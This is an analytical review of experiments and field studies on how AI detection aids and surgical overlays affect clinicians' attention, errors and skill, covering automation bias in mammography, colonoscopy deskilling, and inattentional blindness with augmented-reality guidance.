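In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements of 21 doctors and nurses, ten of them novices, as they watched short colonoscopy clips. Participants pressed a button when they saw a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall. Each watched 29 clips twice, at least three weeks apart, once with the boxes from a commercial computer-aided detection (CADe) system and once without. Seventeen clips contained one polyp each. In the other 12, every box was a false alarm.

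| Median result | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found, of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time to respond | 2.97 s | 2.90 s |
| Normal tissue called a polyp | 4 clips | 6 clips |
| Distance the eyes travelled, all clips | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Distance the eyes travelled, clips without polyps | 369 cm | 330 cm |

The software marked polyps in a median of 1.16 seconds, much faster than the participants, but its boxes did not speed them up. Troya and colleagues suggest that checking each box used up the time saved. The boxes also led both novices and experienced staff to mistake more normal tissue for polyps, which is a commission error. But participants did not follow every box. They looked at false boxes for less than half the time they were on screen, and at brief ones for about a quarter.

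In the clips without polyps, where people have to keep searching, participants' eyes travelled 11% less with the software on. Troya and colleagues suppose that the participants were waiting for a box to appear, and warn that they could then miss a polyp the software doesn't mark. The experiment didn't test this. Participants found as many polyps with the software as without it, but Troya and colleagues report none that the software failed to mark. Participants' eyes may have travelled less because they searched less carefully or because they directed their search better.

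Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, did include targets that the software missed. Their experiment copied a breast-screening routine in which the reader searches the mammogram unaided, then looks again with the computer's marks displayed. They suspected that people would search less thoroughly the first time if they knew marks were coming. They asked 52 non-experts to search 100 synthetic images for clusters of microcalcifications, specks of calcium that can indicate breast cancer. Everyone searched the images both with and without computer marks, and eye tracking worked for 48 participants.

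Before the marks appeared, participants covered significantly less of the image than when no marks were coming. They then found significantly more of the computer-marked targets. Du-Crow and colleagues found no significant difference for the unmarked targets (p = 0.38), which participants should have missed more often if the less complete first search had done harm.

So expecting help can lead people to search less without measurably hurting their performance. The parts of the image they skipped may rarely have contained anything to find, or they may have made up for the short first search once the marks appeared. There may also have been a loss too small for the test to detect. The participants had no professional habits to lose and no patients to worry about, so the result is weak evidence of how radiologists behave after years with an aid.

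Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) also studied how computer marks affect the search for cancers on mammograms. Correct marks reduced the number of missed cancers, but incorrect ones led people to miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. People were also more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the mark. A misplaced mark may do more harm than no mark because people find something there and stop looking.

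Radiologists also look at less of the image when they have a good aid. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists from ten institutions, with between four and 32 years of experience. They used an approved AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the system, they read more accurately and directed less of their gaze at the rest of the breast. The researchers interpreted this as more efficient searching, whereas Troya and colleagues treated a similar change as a warning. Either interpretation can be right, depending on how often the aid misses something, so studies need to combine eye tracking with results on cases where the aid is wrong.

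The size and direction of such changes may also depend on the type of image. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a pilot study of chest X-rays, found changes in reading time, time spent on lesions and how much of the lungs readers looked at. It concluded that readers respond to AI marks differently in different types of imaging.

### When the suggestion is wrong

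In the best-known experiment with wrong suggestions on medical images, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. These suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

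| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Readers at all three levels of experience did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, and differed noticeably only when the suggestions were wrong. Given wrong suggestions, even the very experienced radiologists, who had practiced for more than 15 years on average according to Inside Precision Medicine, gave the right category less than half the time. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this tendency, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Following a suggestion that is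 too high means recalling healthy women for more tests, while following one that is too low could delay a cancer diagnosis.

Every mammogram in the experiment came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have rated it alone. People often describe these figures as a fall in accuracy caused by the aid, which therefore overstates what the experiment measured. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures of around 80%, because a reader who hesitates between two neighbouring categories will tend to pick the one on the screen. The 59.9-point gap therefore combines the help that inexperienced readers got from correct suggestions with the harm that wrong ones did. If those readers would have rated 55% of the mammograms correctly alone, the harm would still be large, at about 35 points.

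The experiment also used an artificially high error rate. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, so the aid was right about as often as Wickens and Dixon's threshold requires. If the inexperienced readers' accuracy depended only on whether a suggestion was right, that error rate would lower their overall score by 18 points (0.30 × 59.9). At one wrong suggestion in 200, the loss would be only 0.3 points, or about 300 extra wrong ratings in 100,000 mammograms. The experiment measures how people respond to a wrong suggestion, so estimating the harm in practice requires multiplying that effect by how often suggestions are wrong.

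Radiologists might also respond differently to a wrong suggestion if they met one every few months instead of every three or four cases, because they would have hardly any chances to grow suspicious. If the 1993 results carry over to mammograms, radiologists would defer even more to an aid that is nearly always right. But other parts of the experiment could have made them defer more than they would at work. No patient depended on the answer, and the researchers chose which mammograms got a wrong category. A real system makes most of its mistakes on particular kinds of images, which radiologists may learn to recognise. Sánchez reads the study as proof that radiologists are susceptible, but not as a usable estimate of how susceptible they are, and that seems right.

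### Cancers that a real system missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided two of these difficulties by using the mistakes of a commercial product and having the same people read the same mammograms with and without AI. The ten readers worked in the English national breast-screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, while a camera followed their eyes. The software marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

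The researchers chose cases so that the software was often wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14. It had correctly marked 26 cancers, and the other six cases were normal and had no false alarms.

The software missed 14 of the cancers. Readers detected a median of 71% of these (about ten) when they read alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI. The cancers they missed with the AI are omission errors, and their unaided results show that they could have avoided many of them.

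The readers handled the false alarms better. They correctly cleared only 21% of the 14 normal cases when reading alone, but 39% when they saw the software's marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, on which the software had placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. Perhaps a low score reassured them about a region that had already worried them.

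If so, the two results may have a common cause. With the software on, readers judged fewer of the missed cancers and fewer of the normal cases suspicious. They may have wanted more evidence before recalling a woman, and treated a low score or an empty image as a reason not to recall her. That would be automation bias more than complacency, because the readers would have looked at the suspicious area.

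The eye-movement data support the same conclusion. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without, a difference of about one fixation every half minute. That seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before, although an average over the whole image can't show whether the lost fixation would have landed on the tumour. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that fixations changed only when the software was wrong.

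Whether the readers were unreasonable depends heavily on how the cases were selected. Of the 20 cases in which the software either missed a cancer or correctly found nothing, 14 were cancers, so the lack of a correct mark was a very poor reason for reassurance. In ordinary screening, it is a good reason. Suppose that six women in 1,000 have a cancer, and that the software marks five of the six and leaves 600 of the 1,000 mammograms unmarked. Only one of those 600 unmarked mammograms then contains a cancer. Readers who expected similar odds in the test set would have been badly misled, even if that expectation serves them well in the clinic.

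That defence is limited because the readers also had the mammogram itself, and on their own they had found most of these cancers in it. When the software marked nothing, a sensible reader would become slightly less suspicious of a doubtful shadow but would not dismiss a clear finding. Measuring how often readers discounted doubtful shadows and how often they dismissed clear findings would require a record of how sure they were before they saw the software's marks.

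Another weakness is that everyone read without AI first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks could have affected the results. But remembering the cases should have improved the second reading, which makes the fall in sensitivity more convincing. The exact size of the fall is very uncertain because there were only ten readers and 14 missed cancers.

### Experiments with smaller or mixed effects

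Wrong advice sometimes has a smaller effect than in these two studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) assessed simulated breast-imaging cases with an estimate of cancer risk from a language model. The estimate fitted the case in half of the 300 assessments. In the other half, the researchers had deliberately made it wrong, for example by giving a benign case an intermediate risk instead of a low one.

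Residents chose the correct BI-RADS category in 72.7% of assessments when given a correct estimate and in 62.0% when given a wrong one. This difference of 10.7 points was not quite statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 21.6) and was much smaller than the 60-point difference among inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Early-stage residents did significantly worse with wrong estimates, while advanced residents were about as accurate with wrong estimates as with correct ones.

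One possible reason is the form of the advice. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists an answer on the same scale they had to use themselves, so they could accept it without thinking. A risk estimate still has to be translated into a category, which may make the reader consider the image again. Wrong estimates still affected the residents' decisions about what to do next for the patient, which were correct in 84.0% of assessments with a fitting estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. Some residents seem to have kept the right description of the image but acted on the wrong risk estimate.

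Changing one's mind after seeing an AI result can also be reasonable, and accuracy scores don't show why someone did it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked residents for their reasons. When they changed a mammogram's category, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, some trusted the AI more than their first judgement, and some gave another or an unclear reason, in roughly equal numbers. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI. Going back to the image and finding a missed lump is a good use of the aid, but someone who only feels surer has learned nothing new about the image and may be less inclined to look again.

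Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Doctors may therefore be as willing to follow a mistaken colleague as a mistaken machine, which would make the word *automation* in *automation bias* misleading. An AI aid differs from a colleague in that it produces a result for every image, and thousands of readers may receive the same mistake.

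Researchers have studied this less outside breast imaging and colonoscopy. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites one experiment in pathology, where doctors examine tissue samples. An AI assistant improved the doctors' overall performance but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. The paper found no experiment that gave sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they were scanning a patient. In live ultrasound, the operator both chooses the view and interprets it, so an aid could also affect which images are available to check.

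Results from large trials in routine care are much more favourable than those from the reader experiments. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If readers had often dismissed cancers that the software failed to mark, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, and the AI-supported programme met the trial's statistical test for being no worse than standard reading.

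This result is compatible with the experiments, because radiologists may well have missed some unmarked cancers that they would have found alone, while the software helped them find a larger number that they would have missed. The trial compared only the overall results of the two programmes, so it cannot separate these effects. It does show, at least for that software in that programme, that any cancers missed through misplaced trust were too few to outweigh the gains.

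## What surgeons notice and miss with an overlay on the screen

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram is looking for cancer, which is also what the software marks. In surgery, the software may colour one or two structures, but the surgeon also has to notice bleeding at the edge of the picture, a swab left behind, or a nerve in an unusual place. An overlay could therefore help surgeons see the structures it marks but make them worse at noticing everything else.

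Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately. Four experiments published between 2013 and 2015 tested whether people notice things that the overlay does not mark, using overlays made from scans or models of the anatomy, without AI. Experiments with AI overlays, published in 2024 and 2026, tested how well people recognise the structures that the software marks.

### How following an outline can hide other things

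Psychologists study inattentional blindness by giving people an absorbing visual task and adding something unexpected. In the best-known version, people watch a video and count how often one team passes a basketball. About half of them fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on the subject and its few medical applications. In the laboratory, people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are already following. Those who tracked black shapes on a screen noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed for those who tracked white shapes. By the same logic, a surgeon following a bright coloured line may be less likely to notice a dull piece of metal in the tissue.

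People can also look directly at an object without noticing it. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Overlays can also cause misses that have nothing to do with attention. A solid patch of colour may cover the object, which is a fault in the graphics. Navigation equipment also adds work, because someone has to keep the tracked instrument in the tracking camera's view.

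### Four experiments with objects nobody mentioned

In the first of these experiments, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (*Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, 2013) had 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steer an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Fifteen saw outlines of hidden structures, such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves, drawn over the endoscope's view, and the other 17 saw the view without outlines. Nobody told either group that the cadaver also contained a loose screw and an optic nerve that hung down into the sinus, where a surgeon could damage it.

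The participants with the overlay steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 without it. If the overlay had made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about three times in 10,000.

Dixon's group repeated the exercise in 2014 with 50 participants. Half had the overlay, and this time the other half had the same navigation information on a second monitor instead. Fifteen of the 25 with the second monitor noticed the screw, compared with eight of the 25 with the overlay. The groups were small, so this difference is only suggestive (p ≈ 0.09 by an exact test). Almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve. This time, steering was no better with the overlay than with the second monitor, so the gain in the earlier experiment probably came from having the navigation information rather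 than from where it was displayed.

Marcus, Pratt and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative effectiveness and safety of image guidance systems in surgery*, tested 50 novices in five groups of ten. Each participant had to find an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inside a model head that also contained an unexpected surgical clip. One group had no guidance. Another had a conventional navigation display, which shows three views of the scan on a separate screen. The other three groups each had a different overlay: solid colour, a wire mesh, or a partly transparent picture that participants could call up on demand.

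Only the fourth experiment, by the surgeon Archie Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, found no harm from overlays. According to Hults and colleagues, 73 surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid one. A swab was visible near the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. About half of the participants also had to count the movements of two instruments.

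| Unexpected object | No guidance | Guidance on a separate screen | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw or nerve (2013) | 12 of 17 | – | 1 of 15 |
| Screw (2014) | – | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Surgical clip (2015) | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Solid 2 of 10; mesh 4 of 10; on demand 4 of 10 |
| Swab (2015) | 7 of 24 | – | Wireframe 7 of 24; solid 5 of 25 |
| Suture (2015) | 22 of 24 | – | Wireframe 22 of 24; solid 22 of 25 |

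Counting instrument movements had a much larger effect on whether people saw the swab than the overlay did. Three of the 39 people who were counting noticed it, compared with 16 of the 34 who were just watching. Nearly everyone saw the suture in the centre, whether or not they were counting.

Hughes-Hallett and colleagues suggested that workload also explains the earlier results, because Dixon's participants had to manage the tracking equipment while they steered. The model-head experiment fits this explanation fairly well, because people whose guidance was on a separate screen, where it covered nothing in their view, missed the clip as often as those with a mesh or on-demand overlay. Solid colour had the lowest count, but a difference of two people between groups of ten is far too small to rank the displays.

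Participants may also have missed the clip because it spent less time in view. Marcus and colleagues found that every form of guidance shortened the task and the instrument's path, and someone who goes straight to the aneurysm sees less of the model head along the way. A surgeon who finds the target faster would then miss more of the surroundings even with good attention. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of how long the clip was visible to each participant.

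The video result is weaker evidence that overlays are harmless than it first appears. Its viewers were not operating, and they could ignore the overlay because neither counting movements nor simply watching required it. A surgeon steering by an outline can't ignore it, and Dixon's participants were steering this way when they missed the screw.

### How good this evidence is

Hults and colleagues doubt that these experiments isolate inattentional blindness. A proper test requires that the object be completely unexpected, that participants can do their main task without noticing it, and that researchers ask them directly whether they saw it. A participant who spots one odd object may start looking for others, so only the first counts as unexpected. All the overlay experiments except the one with the clip used two objects at once.

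This objection matters less than it might seem for the 2013 experiment. Of the 17 people without the overlay, seven noticed the screw, seven noticed the nerve, and 12 noticed at least one of them, so only two noticed both. The comparison of 12 with one counts everyone who noticed either object, so it does not depend on what they saw afterwards. Having two objects to notice probably raised the count, but it did so in both groups. The experiment is therefore more useful for testing whether the overlay made surgeons miss more than for estimating how often they would miss a single screw, which it does poorly.

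The way the researchers questioned participants is a more serious weakness. They first asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual and ended by asking whether they had noticed a screw. Only four of the 32 reported anything unusual at the start, and the much higher counts came from the more specific questions. Some people may have seen the screw but not thought it worth mentioning, and others may have falsely remembered seeing it once they were asked. Hults and colleagues also criticize Dixon's group for not saying which question was the main measure, and Marcus and colleagues for reporting only that they had prompted participants.

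Hults and colleagues acknowledge that it makes no difference to the patient whether a miss results from inattentional blindness or from dividing attention between tasks, but the cause may affect the remedy. Tests of attention and memory predict fairly well how people cope with divided attention, so a hospital could in principle select or train staff for it. But a meta-analysis of 74 samples found that such tests do very little to predict who will notice something truly unexpected. For misses of that kind, a second person with a different task might be more useful than a more attentive surgeon.

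It is also unclear whether experience protects surgeons. Neither of Dixon's experiments found a difference between surgeons and trainees, but the groups were too small to show one reliably. In another experiment in the review, medical students and anaesthesiologists watched a simulated operation without an overlay. When the patient's head moved unexpectedly, 38 of the 46 students noticed, compared with 13 of the 31 anaesthesiologists. Experts know where trouble usually starts, which may make them less likely to notice something elsewhere.

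### A perfect overlay and a picture beside it

Misalignment could cause some of the trouble with overlays, since an outline that doesn't quite fit the tissue takes effort to interpret. *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019) removed this problem by using a simulator, which stores the exact position of everything in the scene. Thirty-six experienced surgeons each performed a simulated gallbladder removal. The researchers then randomly assigned each surgeon to perform three more with a perfectly aligned overlay, with an unaligned guidance image beside the main view, or with no guidance.

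Both kinds of guidance led to significantly fewer perforations and serious complications than no guidance. This is important evidence for overlays because it concerns injuries, not just steering accuracy. But the surgeons with the image beside the main view had fewer of these complications than those with the overlay, and they moved their instruments less. Surgeons with the overlay found it more distracting. They took longer than either other group to clear the tissue around the cystic duct, the stage when surgeons most need to tell the ducts apart.

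The separate image may have worked better because surgeons could consult it only when they needed it. An on-demand overlay might offer the same advantage, but the trial did not test one. The trial measured injuries and efficiency, and it included no object like the screw or the clip. The surgeons with the separate image may therefore still have missed things elsewhere, as the novices with the separate navigation screen did.

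### Recognising injuries to an organ that AI has coloured

The best evidence that AI overlays help comes from the trial by Ryu and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned half of the surgeons to watch plain video clips and the other half to watch the same clips with colours added by EUREKA, a commercial system made by the Japanese company Anaut. All the surgeons clicked when they thought an injury had occurred. Most of those who saw the plain video missed the ureter injuries.

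| Injury | Recognised at any time, plain video | Recognised at any time, with AI | Recognised as it happened, plain video | Recognised as it happened, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 22.7% | 40.0% | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 28.0% | 50.7% | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Pancreas | 70.7% | 77.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The differences were statistically significant for the two ureter injuries but not for the pancreas. To recognize an injury as it happened, a reviewer had to name the right organ during the 10 or 18 seconds in which the surgeon was causing the damage. This measure is more demanding and closer to preventing harm, although clicking on a recording doesn't show that the reviewer would have stopped cutting.

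In each of the two clips that contained no injury, 88.0% of surgeons with the overlay correctly reported none, compared with 90.7% and 80.0% without it. The extra detections therefore did not come from surgeons calling everything an injury.

Ryu and colleagues propose that the colour widened the surgeons' attention. A surgeon watching the point where the instrument meets the tissue may forget about a ureter a few centimetres away, and the colour is a reminder. Dixon's group described the opposite effect, a narrowing of attention. The same overlay could have either effect, depending on whether the danger lies in the coloured structure or elsewhere. Ryu's group did not track eye movements or include a comparison group that saw a meaningless coloured patch in the same place, so they cannot tell whether the surgeons understood the anatomy better or simply looked where the colour was.

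The overlay helped even though it was incomplete. In the routine operation, it coloured part of the ureter but not the damaged stretch, where urine later leaked into view. Nobody has published how accurate this ureter model is. A related model for hysterectomy had a Dice score of about 0.51. The Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so two outlines of equal size that share half their area score 0.5. Thin structures such as the ureter tend to score low because a slight sideways shift removes much of the overlap.

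Surgeons who already held Japan's certificate of laparoscopic skill may have gained less from the overlay than uncertified surgeons. Among certified surgeons, 19 of the 27 with the overlay recognised the pancreatic injury (70.4%), compared with 22 of the 26 without it (84.6%). Uncertified surgeons did better with the overlay, at 81.3% compared with 63.3%. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the colours may interfere with an expert's established way of searching.

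This result is weak evidence. The shortfall among certified surgeons is about four people and is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). A test of whether the overlay affected certified and uncertified surgeons differently gave p = 0.035, but the researchers ran that test on three injuries without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if there were no real difference for any of the three, at least one result that strong would appear about one time in ten. On both ureter injuries, the certified surgeons did slightly better with the overlay than without it.

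Anaut has a stake in the outcome, and one of the ten authors works for the company. The lead author has also previously received research funding from it. The company did not fund this trial, and its employee took no part in the statistical analysis or in judging the results. Random assignment and an outcome recorded by mouse clicks also leave less room for bias than a panel's opinion would, but an independent repetition with more than three injuries would still be useful.

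The trial does not contradict the experiments with screws and clips, because in every video with an injury, the overlay marked the organ the surgeon had damaged, and the reviewers knew they were looking for injuries. To find out whether colouring the ureter makes surgeons miss other things, researchers would have to show them a coloured ureter and a torn blood vessel in the same video.

### Who improves when AI draws the outline

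In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit of AI assistance at each level of training. They asked 24 people to outline the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland, on six still images, then showed each person the AI's outline on top of their own and let them change their answer.

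| Participants (six in each group) | Mean Dice score alone | Mean Dice score after seeing the AI outline |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% |
| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% |

Participants left out the centre of the sella in eight of 144 drawings before they saw the AI's outline, and in none of the 144 afterwards. This may be the most useful result, because a surgeon who misplaces the centre is about to open the wrong bone. The share of the drawn area outside the true sella also fell. Straying outside the sella is dangerous because the carotid arteries run alongside it.

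The students finished with higher scores than the experts, but those scores reflect copying more than perception, because a student who adopts a good outline gets a good score without learning to recognise the sella. The experts relied more on their own drawings, and their scores barely changed. Experts also don't fully agree on the boundary. When two consultants outlined the same images independently, the Dice score between their drawings was only 85.2%.

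The AI made some drawings worse. The students' scores rose on 24 of their 36 drawings but fell on eight, and the experts' scores fell on six. These counts are approximate, because the paper also reports that the students changed only 25 drawings, but 32 scores changed. They still suggest that beginners accept bad corrections along with good ones, just as inexperienced radiologists accepted wrong mammogram categories.

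The design probably overstates the AI's benefit a little. Everyone drew without help first, so the second drawing also benefited from a second look, and no group looked twice without the AI. The researchers chose clear frames with little blood in the way. Some of the researchers work for a company owned by Medtronic, which also makes the software that participants used for drawing.

### When the overlay is in the wrong place

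Few experiments have given surgeons a deliberately wrong overlay. The closest ones ask people to judge whether an overlay fits. This is easier in one respect than operating with it, because the participants know it may be wrong.

In *Registration Sanity Check for AR-guided Surgical Interventions* (2023), Condino, Cutolo and colleagues drew virtual teeth, gum margins or orthodontic brackets over the patient's own in pictures from a real jaw operation. They shifted these overlays by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 mm, or rotated them to produce errors of about the same size. Thirty-six people with technical or medical backgrounds judged 114 such images.

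Participants caught misaligned overlays most easily with brackets, where the median detection rate was 79.2%. They recognised sound alignments best with teeth, but the median participant still accepted only 64.3% of the sound images. Experience with augmented reality made no difference, and misalignment was harder to see in some directions than in others.

These errors were small, and a surgeon would presumably notice a one-centimetre shift more readily. But the participants could compare each virtual tooth with a real one just behind it. If an overlay shows a vessel inside the liver, the surgeon has nothing visible to compare it with. Condino and colleagues also note that surgeons usually check alignment only once, at a single point straight after registration, although alignment can get worse during the operation.

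*Feeling the Stakes*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, tested whether people judge an overlay more accurately when a mistake seems to have consequences. Volunteers decided whether an outline of a vertebra matched an X-ray well enough for a needle to go in. Some worked in an office, and others in a mock operating room where a robot moved a needle towards a dummy patient whenever they accepted the alignment. The volunteers in the mock operating room felt that their decisions had more impact and clicked on the display about twice as often. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 70% in the office, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

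Guessing would have given about 50%, so neither group was good at the task, and looking harder did not noticeably help. The analysis covered only 18 people from a university, nine in each setting, who each judged six cases. Surgeons might do much better, since they know what a vertebra should look like from different angles.

Both experiments tested whether people could spot a misplaced overlay when they were checking for one. A surgeon in the middle of an operation has other things to do and may have seen the same overlay fit correctly for months. It is unknown how often such a surgeon would notice a displaced outline, or how far it would have to move first. The mammography experiments suggest that many would follow the displaced outline. But unlike a radiologist reading a finished image, a surgeon can also pull on the tissue, feel some resistance and see what lies underneath before cutting.

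Researchers could use a simulator to test whether surgeons notice an overlay error, without risk to patients. Surgeons would perform a series of operations with an accurate overlay until, late in the series, the outline of the ureter or bile duct shifted by a few millimetres without warning. The researchers could record who pauses to check and who cuts in the wrong place. They would also need a comparison group operating without an overlay, because even unaided surgeons sometimes cut the wrong duct.

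## Whether colonoscopists detect less without AI after using it

Experiments with overlays and marked images last from an afternoon to a few weeks, so they can't show how months of work with an aid affect a doctor's own ability to see. The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy. Many endoscopy units already record each doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR), and staff can easily switch the detection software off.

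Patients examined by doctors with a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. The ADR tends to rise when computer-aided detection (CADe) is on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it, although studies of routine practice have often found no gain. Randomised trials of this kind compare aided and unaided examinations over the same months, so they can't show whether the unaided rate has changed since the software was introduced.

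### A fall at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had joined a randomised trial of CADe. The centres introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021, and it came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The same doctors therefore continued to do some colonoscopies without AI, and the researchers could compare these with those the doctors had done before the software arrived.

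The study covered diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly three months before and three months after the AI was introduced, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on the days without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms made almost no difference, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

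The doctors found advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal growths most likely to turn into cancer, at the same rate as before, about six per 100 colonoscopies. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The adenomas they no longer found were therefore probably small. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the confidence interval for the change runs from about three fewer to three more per 100 colonoscopies, so the doctors could have found a third fewer without a detectable difference in this study.

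The fall was very uneven across the four centres. The later-period figures in this table are the paper's totals minus the earlier counts.

| Centre | ADR before AI | ADR after AI arrived, on days without it | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
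| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that a decrease in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". Only four of the 19 doctors improved. But a few doctors strongly affect the result. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for about two-thirds of the fall. There is no obvious reason why a doctor's sex should matter here, and it is more likely that a handful of doctors had very high rates that autumn. Without Centre 3, the fall shrinks to 4.5 points and its interval just includes zero (−9.5 to 0.6).

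The published confidence interval is also probably too narrow. The regression model included a different starting rate for each doctor but seems to have assumed that AI affected all of them equally. If doctors respond differently, the effective sample size is closer to the number of doctors (19) than to the number of colonoscopies (1,443).

### What else changed that winter

One result in the supplementary analysis is hard to explain by lost skill alone. On days with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), a lower rate than the 28.4% before they had any AI. If they had only become worse at spotting adenomas unaided, the software should have made up for at least part of the loss on AI days. We would expect lower rates on both kinds of day if something unrelated to AI had made adenomas rarer or harder to find that winter. But the difference between AI days and the earlier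 baseline was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let x be the fall due to outside causes, which affect every day alike. Let b be the number of points the software adds on AI days, and y the number that doctors have lost when working without it. Then

unaided days: 28.4 − x − y = 22.4

AI days: 28.4 − x + b = 25.3

Subtracting the first from the second gives b + y ≈ 3, so the software's help and the doctors' loss add up to about 3 points. If the software added nothing, doctors lost 3 points and outside causes account for the other 3 points of the fall. If the software added 3 points, doctors lost nothing and outside causes explain the whole fall. If it had added the 8 points typical of the randomised trials, doctors would have to have improved at detection without it.

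The algebra assumes that doctors search as well on AI days as they did before, but they may not. Troya and colleagues recorded shorter eye movements with the software on, and a doctor who leaves some of the searching to the software could detect less than the old baseline even with its help. In that case, y could be larger than 3. The gap itself is also uncertain, with an interval from about −1.5 to 7.5 points, so the Polish figures do not establish that the software helped at these centres.

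Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest, from the same numbers, that the doctors' unaided rate in many randomised trials had already dropped because they were using AI for other patients. This would make the software look more useful than it is. In Poland, someone who looked only at the months after AI arrived would see a 3-point benefit and miss the earlier decline in the unaided rate. Zhou finds the idea difficult to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used AI before.

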